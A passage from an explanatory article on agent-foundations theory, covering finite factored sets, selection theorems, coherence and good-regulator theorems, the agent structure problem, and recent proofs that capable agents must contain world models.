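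So the inference needs an assumption that rules out such accidents. Pearl's method assumes *faithfulness*, which means that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph. Garrabrant instead assumes that the probabilities are in *general position*, meaning that partitions are independent only if they are orthogonal. Dependence needs no similar assumption because, by the fundamental theorem, dependent partitions aren't orthogonal, provided that the factors themselves are independent.

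General position is a strong requirement because it applies to every partition, not just to a chosen list of variables. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 possible worlds, which can be partitioned in astronomically many ways, and each pair of partitions is another opportunity for a coincidence.

It also excludes some ordinary probabilities, such as the 1/2 of a fair coin, as Garrabrant acknowledged to Filan in *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), an AXRP interview. People often create such probabilities by splitting data at the median. Suppose that 30% of people are above the median in both height and age, 30% in neither, 20% only in height, and 20% only in age. Whether someone is above the median in exactly one of the two is then independent of height and, separately, of age. The two-bit argument therefore puts height before age and also age before height.

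This mistake is at least detectable, because no factored set fits all the independences, whereas nothing in the table with the 82% coin reveals the error. Filan also pointed out that a computer can output only countably many numbers, so a theory that excludes special cases may exclude every probability a computer could assign. To address this, Garrabrant suggested adding symmetries to a factored set, such as a rule that two coins are interchangeable. But the fundamental theorem wouldn't carry over directly, and Garrabrant didn't know what inference would look like with these symmetries.

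Data from changing conditions could help. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an independence must come from the structure if it holds throughout some range, however small, of the distributions that a factored set allows. If the bits still differ 90% of the time after someone changes how often the first bit is 0, a coincidence becomes less plausible. The theorem requires the independence to hold under every small change to the factors' probabilities, so testing a few changes provides evidence but not proof.

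### How much data would it take?

Real data give only approximate frequencies, and Garrabrant told Filan that the method makes most sense when someone can repeat a trial "an obnoxious number of times". Neither Garrabrant's original work nor the 2024 paper specifies how many repetitions are enough.

In the two-bit table, only about 30 of 300 observations would have a first bit of 0, so an estimate of how often the bits differ in those cases would typically be off by 5 or 6 percentage points. Suppose the bits actually differ 90% of the time when the first bit is 0 and 88% of the time when it is 1. With 300 observations, an analyst could not reliably distinguish this from exact independence, and might well conclude that X comes before Y.

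But in the exact distribution, X and Z are dependent, and there are no other useful independences. A model with a single factor then fits the distribution, and in that model nothing comes strictly before anything else. A difference of two percentage points is therefore enough to turn a definite order into no conclusion. People using graph-based methods also have to decide when a small dependence counts as zero, so this problem isn't specific to factored sets. Applying the theory to data would still require a statistical version of it, with error rates.

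### Is there an algorithm?

Garrabrant left open whether the inference problem is decidable even with perfect lists of orthogonalities, meaning whether some program could always work out if a given time order follows from those lists.

A program can look for models in which the order fails, checking factored sets from smallest to largest. It will eventually find such a model if one exists, but otherwise it will never stop, because there are infinitely many models to check. An upper limit on the size of the models that matter, given the number of observable outcomes, would make the search finite, but Garrabrant had no such limit. A program could also search for proofs like the one for two bits, which combine facts about which histories overlap. Garrabrant hoped that someone would write such a program, but it wasn't clear that the search could be efficient. In 2021, he described the existing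 examples of inference as "a couple proofs of concept".

Even a good algorithm might have few independences from which to infer time order. Garrabrant observed that if a model has many more worlds than outcomes, and the rule connecting them is random, the outcomes probably have no useful independences. The two-bit example works because the observer sees exactly the right combination of factors.

Garrabrant suggested a way round this. Ten binary factors give 1,024 worlds, and ten numbers fix the probabilities of the factors. If an observer can distinguish 100 outcomes, an arbitrary distribution over those outcomes takes 99 numbers to specify. The factors can therefore produce only a tiny fraction of the possible distributions, and an observer might recognize the pattern without finding any independence. *Causal inference via algebraic geometry* uses equations in a similar way for two bits.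 Garrabrant didn't develop the idea into a method for larger problems.

### Does "before" mean "causes"?

Suppose Alice reads three of ten sealed numbers and Bob reads all ten. Alice's knowledge depends on three factors, and Bob's depends on those three and seven more, so Alice's knowledge comes strictly before Bob's. This holds even if they never meet, and even though telling Alice something false would not change what Bob knows.

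Mayer gives a condition under which the order does imply causation. Each observed variable must have its own source of randomness, which can affect other variables only through that variable. The Alice and Bob example fails this condition because Bob reads Alice's numbers directly. When the condition holds, if one variable's history is contained in another's, the first is a direct or indirect cause of the second.

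Mayer also extends the two-bit inference to ordinary numbers. If one quantity is independent of its sum with another, and this isn't a coincidence, then the first is a cause of the second. For example, suppose a shop orders enough stock each week to reach a target that varies independently of what is left on the shelves. The leftover stock plus the order equals the target, so the leftover stock is independent of that sum. We can infer that the leftovers influence the order and not the reverse.

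Mayer calls this a toy setting and leaves a general method of causal discovery to future work. The 2024 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues also contains no discovery algorithm or data analysis, although they hope their work will help with problems such as finding the objects in an image when the given variables are pixels. The latest extension of the theory appears to be the April 2025 version of Mayer's paper.

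Interest among AI safety researchers seems to have peaked early. The AI Alignment Forum's *Finite Factored Sets* page lists 15 posts. Eleven date from around the time of Garrabrant's announcement, and none are from the last two years. One of the early posts, by Appel (writing as Diffractor), covers spaces with countably many factors. Posts on one forum are a rough measure, but none of these suggest that people were applying the method to data.

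### Better concepts and less circular agents

Garrabrant hoped that the theory could identify good concepts as well as put events in order. Suppose a symbol is either 0 or 1 and either green or blue, and that independent processes choose its number and colour. Someone could instead describe it by its number and whether it is "grue", defined here as a green 0 or a blue 1. Number and grueness together contain the same information as number and colour. But number is independent of colour, while it depends on grueness unless the probabilities are special. The two-bit argument therefore puts colour before grueness, which gives a statistical reason to treat colour as the more basic concept.

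Garrabrant thought something similar might help researchers understand neural networks, whose individual neurons could be mixtures like grue. Filan objected that finding good concepts is a different problem from finding the concepts a system actually uses. That seems right, since a network might well use a concept like grue. Garrabrant and colleagues mention an interest in this application but don't develop it.

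The main hope was that finite factored sets would help with embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Filan gave the example of a Go player who predicts the outcome of a move and then plays it. The prediction influences the move, and the move influences the outcome. If we also draw an arrow from the outcome to the prediction because the two match, we get a loop, which causal graphs don't allow.

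Garrabrant's answer is to treat the prediction as a less detailed version of the result. In a factored set, a less detailed description never comes after the more detailed one it simplifies, because it can't depend on any additional factors. The prediction can therefore come first, then the move, and then the full result, with no loop. Filan pointed out that predictions can be wrong, and a wrong prediction isn't a simplified version of the result. Garrabrant agreed, but thought a high-level model could often ignore the difference, as we do when we assume two calculators will give the same answer.

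This is a promising way to describe a player who predicts well, but it isn't a theorem about how such a player should choose. Garrabrant's work on embedded agency produced examples and the exact definitions of counterfactuals and observations described earlier, but no performance guarantee like the infra-Bayesian theorem on Newcomb's problem. Shah noted in 2021 that, apart from a few examples of causal inference, the applications that motivated the theory had yet to be done. Three years later, the paper by Garrabrant and colleagues still discussed agents only as a possible use.

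In 2021, Garrabrant expected to focus on applications and thought factored sets with symmetries were the extension most likely to be worth pursuing personally, because they might help with embedded agency. Garrabrant's next post listed on the forum, about a year later, was on counterfactuals. For the 2024 paper, Mayer contributed the new formal framework and a more elegant proof of the main theorem, and Magdalena Wache worked out the relationship with causal graphs and wrote most of the text.

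## What is a selection theorem, and was the programme precise?

John Wentworth started from existing organisms, whereas infra-Bayesianism and finite factored sets start from new definitions. Biologists describe the bacterium *E. coli* as gathering information, keeping an internal model of its surroundings and making decisions. But as Wentworth told Filan in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an AXRP interview, the models they write down are simple dynamical systems, with nothing that obviously corresponds to a belief or a decision.

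In *Selection Theorems* (2021), Wentworth proposed studying agents by looking at the processes that produce them. Evolution keeps organisms that reproduce, markets keep traders who make money, and machine-learning training keeps networks that score well. A selection theorem is a result about what structure or behaviour such a process will favour.

Wentworth calls an agent's structure its *type signature*, a programming term for the kinds of input and output a function has. It covers the agent's parts, what passes between them and how they relate to the physical system. *Understanding Selection Theorems*, a 2022 explainer, gives the example of a cleaning robot that prefers a polished floor until the polish is on, then prefers the floor without it, so it applies and removes polish forever. A robot with one fixed ranking of rooms polishes the floor and moves on. A builder who keeps the better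 cleaner therefore ends up with a robot that has a fixed ranking of outcomes, even though the builder selected only for cleaning.

The programme is a request for theorems of a certain form, so nobody could solve or refute it as a whole. The form is also flexible. When a reader mentioned some proofs about how bandit algorithms behave in problems like Newcomb's, Wentworth immediately counted them as a selection theorem. We therefore have to check whether each theorem is exact, and whether the programme's theorems describe anything that selection produces.

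Wentworth expected good enough selection theorems to solve most of the hardest parts of alignment. When Shah asked how, Wentworth answered that researchers could use them to learn what kind of thing human values are, since evolution selected humans, and what to look for when searching a trained network for goals of its own. Wentworth's *Some Existing Selection Theorems* lists results that already had roughly the right form, several of them decades old.

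### Coherence theorems

An agent maximizes expected utility if it gives each outcome a score, weights the scores by probability and picks the option with the highest total. AI safety researchers have often written that any agent that doesn't do this will sometimes play a *dominated* strategy, which is worse than some alternative in at least one way the agent cares about and better in none. If so, selection that removes agents that play dominated strategies should leave expected-utility maximizers.

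In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley looked up the theorems usually cited for this claim and found that none establishes it. The table follows Thornley's account.

| Result | Assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Preferences over lotteries obey four axioms | The agent acts as if maximizing expected utility |
| Savage's theorem | Preferences obey a different set of axioms | The same, with the probabilities also derived from the preferences |
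| Dutch book argument | Degrees of belief break the laws of probability | Some set of bets guarantees the agent a loss |
| Complete class theorem | Preferences are complete and transitive | Every undominated policy maximizes expected utility for some probabilities |

The missing step is *completeness*, which requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it, but they might well still have no preference. No utility function can represent preferences like these.

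The gap could cost them money if they ignore which options they have already turned down. They might swap the egg for the album, then the album for the egg minus a dollar. Neither swap goes against their preferences, yet they end up a dollar poorer. Thornley answers that they can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. This rule blocks the second swap, and they lose nothing by following it because they don't prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album. Thornley shows that such a rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades and its own later choices.

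Shah objected that every theorem has assumptions and that a summary in English can't list them all. Another commenter on Thornley's essay said that one could equally say there are no impossibility theorems about voting, because those have assumptions too. Shah also gave a small coherence theorem. If an agent names a price it would pay for every possible swap, and no series of swaps can drain it of money, then its preferences aren't circular. But having non-circular preferences is a much weaker property than maximizing expected utility, and an agent with a price for every swap already has complete preferences, as Shah acknowledged.

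Thornley and Shah eventually agreed about the mathematics and disagreed only about whether earlier writers had made a serious error. Thornley's point is more damaging to a selection theorem than to a theory of rational choice, where one can defend completeness as a requirement of reason. A selection theorem that assumes complete preferences gives us no grounds to expect selection to produce them.

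### Committees of subagents

Wentworth had already noticed that some systems nobody can exploit don't maximize a utility function. Financial markets are the main example. What a market will trade depends on who currently holds what, so it has an internal state that the coherence theorems leave out. Wentworth argued in 2019 that such a system behaves like a committee of utility maximizers that makes a trade only if no member loses by it. *Some Existing Selection Theorems* says that this was proved only for cases without probabilities and that the general version was a conjecture.

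Wentworth retracted the claim that these committees are stable after an argument from Soares. *Why Not Subagents?*, which Wentworth wrote with David Lorell in 2023, explains the argument with two people, John and David, who share a pizza and change the topping only if both prefer the new one.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

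John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they would end up with mushroom 30% of the time, anchovy 40% and pepperoni 30%. They could sign a contract under which each gives up his veto with a probability chosen to shift 10 percentage points from mushroom to anchovy and 10 from anchovy to pepperoni. Mushroom then falls to 20%, anchovy stays at 40% and pepperoni rises to 40%. Each gains 0.1 in expected utility, so a committee that can make contracts has a reason to keep completing its preferences until it acts like a single utility maximizer.

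Wentworth and Lorell present this as a sketch and list its weak points. John and David ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they sign the contract, and they must have the same beliefs about which swaps will come up. The sketch also treats incomplete preferences as a disagreement between members with vetoes. Thornley's collector is one person who has no view on how eggs compare with albums, so there may be no separate members to sign a contract.

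### The Kelly rule

Of these results, only the Kelly rule is directly about selection. It applies to someone who makes a long series of independent bets and can stake any share of their wealth on each. Bettors who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth have the highest long-run growth rate with probability 1.

Suppose each bet pays even money and wins 60% of the time. A bettor following the Kelly rule stakes 20% of their wealth each time. After 60 wins and 40 losses, they have 1.2^60 × 0.8^40, or about 7.5 times their original wealth. A bettor who stakes half each time has 1.5^60 × 0.5^40, or about 3% of their original wealth. Staking half gives a higher average over 100 bets, about 13,800 times the original wealth compared with 51 for the Kelly bettor, but that average comes from a few people with extraordinary luck. If we check much later who holds the money, we should expect to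 find Kelly bettors.

Wentworth found the theorem especially interesting because it doesn't depend on any claim about how people ought to bet. But we can infer little from it about a bettor's internal structure. In this example, someone who stakes a fifth of their wealth out of habit does exactly as well as someone who works out the same stake using logarithms.

### Must a good regulator contain a model?

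Conant and Ashby (1970) made a claim about internal structure in their title, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They thought their theorem showed that a brain must model its environment to regulate it successfully and efficiently.

In their theorem, a system is in state *S*, a regulator chooses an action *R*, and the two together determine an outcome *Z*. A regulator is optimal if it minimises the entropy of *Z*, which measures how unpredictable the outcome is. A heater that keeps a room at exactly 60°C is therefore as good as one that keeps it at exactly 20°C.

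The proof is short. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes produces outcome *z*₁ and sometimes *z*₂ from the same system state. Shifting some probability towards whichever is more common overall would make the outcomes more predictable, so the regulator wasn't optimal. Each state must therefore lead to a single outcome. If the regulator still chooses randomly between actions in a given state, those actions all lead to the same outcome, so we can replace the random choice with a fixed action. In the simplest optimal regulator, the action is therefore a function of the state.

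Conant and Ashby call such a function a model. This is a very weak sense of the word, since a regulator that merely copies its input qualifies, and so does one that always takes the same action. They acknowledge that an unnecessarily complex regulator could be just as successful without being a model. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth adds that the proof assumes the regulator observes the system's state directly, so it has no need to infer that state.

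Wentworth first repairs the theorem by giving the regulator only an observation *X* and requiring it to maximize expected utility. The simplest optimal regulator then acts as if it had calculated the probability of each state given *X* and discarded *X*, though it need not actually calculate these probabilities. Alfred Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) extends the original theorem to regulators with imperfect knowledge and noisy outcomes.

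To force the regulator to keep a model, Wentworth splits its information into two stages. The regulator sees *X*, stores something in a memory *M*, then learns *Y* and has to act using only *M* and *Y*. For example, an agent reads a barometer in the evening and writes itself a note. In the morning someone offers it a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price it couldn't have known the night before.

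If one reading means a 30% chance of rain and another means 40%, the agent needs different notes for them, because at a price of 35 cents it should refuse the ticket in one case and buy it in the other. If two readings both mean 30%, the agent should act identically after either, so distinguishing them would waste space. The shortest adequate notes therefore correspond exactly to the probabilities of rain. Wentworth proves this in general, assuming for simplicity that only one policy is optimal. Four conditions do the work, and the example shows what happens without each:

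1. **The agent must act optimally.** If it can tolerate small losses, it can use the same note for 30% and 31%.
2. **Information must arrive in stages.** If the price came with the barometer reading, the agent could decide at once and remember only its decision.
3. **Memory must be costly.** Otherwise the agent could just copy down the reading.
4. **Later information must be able to set many different tasks.** If the price were always 50 cents, the note would only have to record whether rain was more likely than not.

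The theorem proves something about what an agent contains, and its conditions are plausible for an agent with limited memory and varied tasks. But it doesn't show that the agent has a world model in the usual sense. It determines what information the memory holds, but not how the agent computes or uses that information. The note can also use any code, so "17" could stand for a 30% chance of rain. And the set-up assumes that the agent has a separate memory.

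Artificial-life researchers have built many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that an observer can always interpret an agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having a model. The theorem extends to agents with no apparent model, but the model may exist only in the observer's description, not in the agent's parts.

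### Would selection produce these agents?

Selection may not eliminate a dominated strategy. *Some Existing Selection Theorems* says we should expect the better strategy only if it is among the available options and the selection process can find it. For selection to eliminate the dominated strategy, the agent must also meet the situations in which it would lose. Jesse Clifton and a co-author point out that dominance arguments show only that an agent is disposed to play a dominated strategy. For example, an agent that would lose money on a particular series of bets loses nothing if nobody offers them.

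Training also stops well short of the optimum. Wentworth's definition allows for this, since a selection theorem may describe most good solutions, or those that a particular kind of selection favours. But the coherence and Good Regulator theorems are about agents that can't be improved, and none of the four results describes what gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, is likely to find. Thomas Kwa reviewed the proposal about two years later and found it valuable, but he had seen little research on selection theorems in that time.

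Another reviewer, writing as DragonGod, doubted that "agent" was the right target, because a language model trained only to predict text is powerful but doesn't obviously have goals. DragonGod wanted theorems about anything an optimization process produces, whether or not it resembles an agent. The original proposal leaves some room for this, because its open questions include whether a system has goals or a world model at all. But the existing theorems can't show that a system lacks them, since they assume that something is placing bets or regulating a system.

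### Does acting like an agent require being built like one?

In 2019, Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Kwa later offered $5,000 for a precise theorem and a proof, and Wentworth described what would qualify in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022). The theorem should assume that a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of their possible states. It should conclude that the system very probably contains a world model and a search process, as parts that exchange only limited information with the rest of the system. A proof that the system merely behaves as if it had these parts would not win the prize.

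This *agent structure problem* was not well-posed. Wentworth expected that judging entries would mean explaining why they hadn't solved the intended problem, and warned that a convincing counterexample might only show that the description had left something out. The description had left out the word "robustly", which Wentworth added after a reader pointed this out.

The word rules out some easy counterexamples. Alex Flint, another reader, suggested a computer program that takes over distant machines through a security flaw without modelling or planning anything, but it stops working once someone fixes the flaw. Flint's harder example is an algorithm that draws world models at random and adjusts its plan slightly in response to each, giving more weight to those that fit the evidence. It should reach the same plan as an agent that forms its beliefs first, but it never stores its overall beliefs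 anywhere. Flint noted that the algorithm generally needs more computation than such an agent, so a theorem might still hold for the most efficient agents.

The standard counterexample is a lookup table, which lists every possible sequence of observations with an action beside each. Over any finite period, a table can reproduce the behaviour of any agent without modelling or searching. But with ten possible observations per step, a table for 20 steps needs 10^20 rows for the last step alone. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) argues from the size of such tables that an agent in a complex setting must have a world model. This does not follow from size alone, because a system can be far smaller than a table and still have no model.

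Alex Altair and a team of six used size to sharpen the problem in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024). They run every policy in a varied class of environments and keep those that perform well and have a short description. The environments must be varied because a simple trick can succeed in a narrow class, as following the left-hand wall does in any maze without loops. Altair hoped for a result of this form:

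degree of agent structure ≥ *f*(running time, shortfall from ideal performance, description length),

where *f* approaches 1, its value for an ideal agent, as the running time grows, the shortfall shrinks and the limit on length tightens. The limit must still leave room for a real agent, or no good policy would remain.

Altair stressed that this wasn't yet a conjecture, because most of its terms were undefined. The most important undefined term is the degree of agent structure. *Agent structure problem*, a wiki page from Altair's research group Dovetail, calls the claim a "pre-formal conjecture".

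Researchers working with Altair have since proved two small results. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* calculates how short a program must be for us to be sure it isn't a lookup table. If a program answers *n* tests correctly, and all the inputs and outputs are different, a table would have to store 2*n* distinct entries. Even with the best compression, that takes at least 2*n* × log₂(2*n*) bits. A 10,000-bit program that passes 502 such tests therefore can't be a lookup table. It might still compute part of each answer and look up the rest. The post describes the result as a very weak selection theorem.

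*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* uses robustness instead of length. It considers a series of growing environments, each with more starting states and goals than the last, and adds up a policy's chances of success over all of them. A finite table has rows for only some cases and takes a single default action in the rest, so in the long run its total grows no faster than that of a policy that always takes that action. A policy whose total grows faster than that of every one-action policy therefore can't be such a table.

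The proof also assumes that the policy is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input one symbol at a time. A table written as an automaton branches like a tree, and every long input ends in the same state. A more robust policy must take each of at least two actions on infinitely many inputs, so its states must include either more than one loop or a loop through several states.

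That is a proved step from behaviour to structure, but the post describes the structure, a loop through two states, as a long way from agency. A machine that turns left after an even number of symbols and right after an odd number also has such a loop, and it has no world model, search process or goals. Other researchers have obtained stronger conclusions by studying what can be inferred about an agent's world model from its competent behaviour, without trying to establish its whole architecture.

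## What has been proved about what capable agents must contain?

Since 2024, researchers have proved that an agent that performs well enough on a varied set of tasks must contain a world model, meaning that someone could learn from questioning the agent how its environment responds to actions. The first of these results came from Google DeepMind, not from anyone working on Wentworth's programme.

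### Adapting to change requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, asked what an agent has to know to keep making good decisions after its environment changes. In one of their examples, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients to discover its effects. To decide well, the doctor must already know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

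Richens and Everitt model the environment as a set of variables, some of which cause others. The agent makes one decision, and its utility depends on that decision and on some of the variables. A change to the environment can fix a variable at some value or transform its values, and may occur only with some probability. The agent knows which change has occurred. They proved that if the agent decides optimally after every such change, its decisions determine which variables cause which, and with what probabilities, among all the variables that influence its utility.

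For example, suppose a doctor has to diagnose each patient as infected or healthy without any tests, and scores a point for each correct diagnosis. Before the doctor arrives, the hospital gives a cure to a random share of the patients and tells the doctor how large the share is. As the share rises, the best diagnosis switches from "infected" to "healthy" when half of the patients are still infected. If the switch comes at 20%, the original infection rate was 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. If everyone first moves into damp housing and the switch then comes at 37.5%, the infection rate in damp housing must be 0.5/0.625, or 80%. We can therefore learn that damp housing causes infections just by watching the doctor's diagnoses.

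The result also holds approximately for agents that aren't optimal. If an agent's decisions are only slightly worse than the best ones after every change, the errors in the recovered probabilities are at most proportional to this shortfall, called regret, although the recovered model may miss the weakest causal links. Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 random simulated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables. They also proved the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find a policy with low regret after any of these changes.

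The theorem has exceptions, but they depend on coincidences. For example, a variable might affect only how much the utility varies and not its average, so changing it would never alter the best decision. A more serious restriction is that the agent's decision can't affect the environment. This suits a doctor who only makes diagnoses but excludes a robot that moves around. Richens and Everitt used this restriction mainly to simplify the proofs and expected the theorem to hold without it. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up paper whose title describes such an extension.

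### Questioning an agent with either-or goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) studied agents whose actions do affect the environment, and varied the agent's goals instead of the environment.

The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which state it is in. The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A world model here is an approximately correct list of these probabilities. The agent accepts a goal, which is a sequence of steps or a choice between several such sequences. Its *failure rate* δ is a form of regret relative to the best policy for the same goal. If δ is 0.1, the agent's chance of achieving each goal is at least 90% of the best possible chance.

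Imagine a robot that presses a lift button in a lobby. The lift takes it to the roof with an unknown probability *p*, and otherwise to some other floor. We set the robot this goal, for some number *k*:

- Either raise your left arm, then press the button 10 times and reach the roof at most *k* times.
- Or raise your right arm, then press the button 10 times and reach the roof more than *k* times.

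The robot can always get back to the lobby and has no deadline, so the only decision that matters is which arm to raise. If *p* is 0.3, the chance of reaching the roof at most twice is 38%, and the chance of reaching it at most three times is 65%. An optimal robot therefore raises its right arm when *k* is 0, 1 or 2, and its left arm when *k* is 3 or more. Someone who saw only this switch would estimate *p* as 3/10. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and possible next state recovers the whole model.

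A robot with a positive failure rate may switch too early or too late, but Richens and colleagues proved a limit on how far off it can be. With *n* trials in each goal, the error in the estimate of *p* is at most

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / (*n*(1 − δ))).

The table gives this limit for *p* = 0.3.

| Failure rate | 100 trials | 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.048 | 0.0048 |
| 50% | 0.065 | 0.0065 |
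| 90% | 0.145 | 0.0145 |

Even a robot with a failure rate of 90% must know *p* this well, because in a long series of trials most of these choices are between something almost certain and something almost impossible. If the lift goes to the roof 30% of the time, the chance of getting there more than 50 times in 100 is below 1 in 10,000. A robot that chose to aim for more than 50 would have far less than a tenth of the best possible chance of success.

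The limit allows an agent to be ignorant of rare events. If *p* is 0.001, a robot with a failure rate of 10% over 100 trials can act as if the lift never goes to the roof. An agent that is optimal only for single-step goals has to know which action is most likely to succeed, but needn't know any of the probabilities.

Richens and colleagues also ran an experiment in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to produce more capable agents, and repeated the training 10 times with different records. For each level of training, they found the longest goals on which the average failure rate stayed within 4%. The average error in the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of this goal length, as in the theorem. Every agent failed completely on some goals, and the theorem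 guarantees nothing for such agents. The environment was tiny, but the result suggests that the method can still work on them.

The knowledge an agent must have differs between the two DeepMind theorems. Suppose rain and wet ground always appear together as parts of a single state. An agent that knows how its actions change this state can plan perfectly for any goal without knowing whether rain wets the ground or wet ground brings rain. It needs to know the direction of causation only when someone intervenes on one of the two, for example by hosing the ground. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

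Their proof assumes that the agent never chooses at random. A robot that tossed a coin to decide which arm to raise would have at least half the best possible chance of achieving each of these goals, yet nothing about the lift could be learned from its choices. Cifuentes (2026) proved in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* that if the failure rate is below 1/2, the model can still be recovered from random choices, though less precisely. With *p* = 0.3, 100 trials and a failure rate of 10%, the limit on the error rises from 0.048 to 0.074.

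### From worst-case to average regret

A real agent is unlikely to have a guaranteed success rate on every goal. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi 2026) replaces this requirement with a limit on average regret. Nayebi, a machine learning and neuroscience researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, presents the results as selection theorems in Wentworth's sense. Richens et al. cite Wentworth only for his criticism of the Good Regulator theorem.

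Nayebi treats each either-or goal as a bet between two outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. Let *m* be the *margin*, the distance between the more likely outcome's probability and 1/2, and let *w* be the probability that the agent bets on the less likely outcome. Regret is again the relative shortfall from the best possible chance of success. Nayebi's key lemma is that

regret = *w* × 4*m* / (1 + 2*m*).

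For example, if the outcomes have probabilities of 80% and 20%, the margin is 0.3. An agent that makes the wrong bet a tenth of the time succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. That is 7.5% below the best possible 0.8, which matches the formula's 0.1 × 1.2/1.6 = 0.075. Low regret therefore means that the agent rarely makes the wrong bet when the margin is large, but it is weak evidence of this when the margin is tiny. If the probabilities are 51% and 49%, an agent that always makes the wrong bet has a regret of only about 4%.

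To recover a model from the lift bets, Nayebi adds up the robot's probabilities of raising its right arm over all values of *k*. This roughly locates the switch even if the robot sometimes chooses at random. Some of the bets are too close to even for regret to control, so the proof separates them from the rest using a margin parameter γ between 0 and 1/2. If the average regret over all the bets is *r*, the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most

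*t*/√*n* + *r*/*c* + a remainder that shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*,

where *t* = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) and *c* = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). The first term allows for wrong bets when the margin is below γ, and the second for wrong bets when it is larger.

Take γ = 0.25 and an average regret of 0.05. Then *t* is √3, or about 1.73, and *c* is 2/3.

| Trials | Close bets (*t*/√*n*) | Other bets (*r*/*c*) | Remainder, at most about | Limit on average error |
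|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.173 | 0.075 | 0.036 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.075 | 0.0004 | 0.09 |

More trials shrink the first term but not the second. A different γ would lower the limit slightly, but *c* is always below 1, so the limit cannot fall below the average regret.

An average error of 0.09 can be worse than that of a model with no information about the environment. In an environment with 100 states, a model that gives every transition a probability of zero would have an average error of only 0.01, because the true probabilities of the possible next states add up to 1 and so average 0.01. An agent can also do well on the bets without knowing anything about the environment. Suppose a robot always raises its left arm to bet "at most *k* times", then moves at random until it has finished its trials. Most transitions are rare, so this bet is usually right, and with many trials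 the robot's average regret is only about 0.01.

So in a large environment, average regret is evidence of a world model only if it is well below one divided by the number of states. Richens and colleagues' requirement excludes this robot, which is almost certain to fail some of the goals. Nayebi's weaker assumption is more realistic, but an agent can satisfy it by doing well mostly on questions with obvious answers.

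### What an agent has to remember

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must learn if it can't see the full state of its environment. Nayebi answers this with bets about future observations. The agent bets yes or no on whether a certain observation will follow a specified sequence of actions, and then the actions take place.

Suppose a robot sees a green or a red light, then enters a corridor that looks the same either way. If it turns left at the end, it finds a charger with probability 75% after a green light and 25% after a red one. A robot that has forgotten the light has to bet the same way in both cases. If it always bets that it will find the charger, it has no regret after a green light. After a red light, its chance of being right is 25% instead of 75%, which is 2/3 lower, so its regret is 2/3. Its average regret over the two lights is 1/3, and betting at random doesn't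 reduce this.

Nayebi's memory theorem generalises the example. If 30% of an evaluation consists of conflicts like this one, an agent that confuses the two situations every time has an average regret of at least 0.1. An agent with lower regret must remember something that distinguishes the two situations in at least some of these conflicts. This conclusion is firmer than the one about recovering transition probabilities because it concerns distinctions inside the agent's memory, and it makes no assumption about how the memory works.

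Yes-or-no bets can't reveal everything the agent needs to predict, because an optimal agent bets the same way whether the chance of finding the charger is 60% or 90%. To tell these apart, Nayebi offers the agent a choice between the bet and a lottery with a known chance of winning, then varies that chance. An optimal agent switches to the lottery when the lottery's chance of winning exceeds the chance of finding the charger. With *K* evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of *r*, the average squared error in the recovered probabilities is at most 2*r* + 1/(4*K*²). With 10 lotteries and an average regret of 0.005, this bound is 0.0125, or a typical error of about 0.11.

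Three corollaries concern more specific kinds of structure:

- **Modularity.** If the tests fall into separate groups, such as navigation and object handling, a low enough regret forces the agent to keep the distinctions that each group requires. Nayebi calls this informational modularity. It doesn't mean that the agent has a separate module for each group, since one tangled memory could hold all the distinctions.
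- **Tracking the situation.** If the best answer to the same question depends on a hidden condition, such as whether food is scarce, the agent must keep track of that condition. Nayebi compares such variables to emotions in how they function, without claiming that the agent feels anything.
- **Convergence.** Two agents whose regret on the same tests approaches zero must end up with the same memory states, apart from how they label them, if neither remembers more than the tests require and the tests cover every distinction that matters.

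The convergence result depends heavily on its condition, because low regret ensures that agents remember enough, but nothing in the theorem prevents them from remembering more than they need. A large neural network may well keep details that no test requires, and then two equally successful networks could have quite different memories. Nayebi reports no experiments that check how closely real agents meet these conditions.

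### Do the test goals resemble training?

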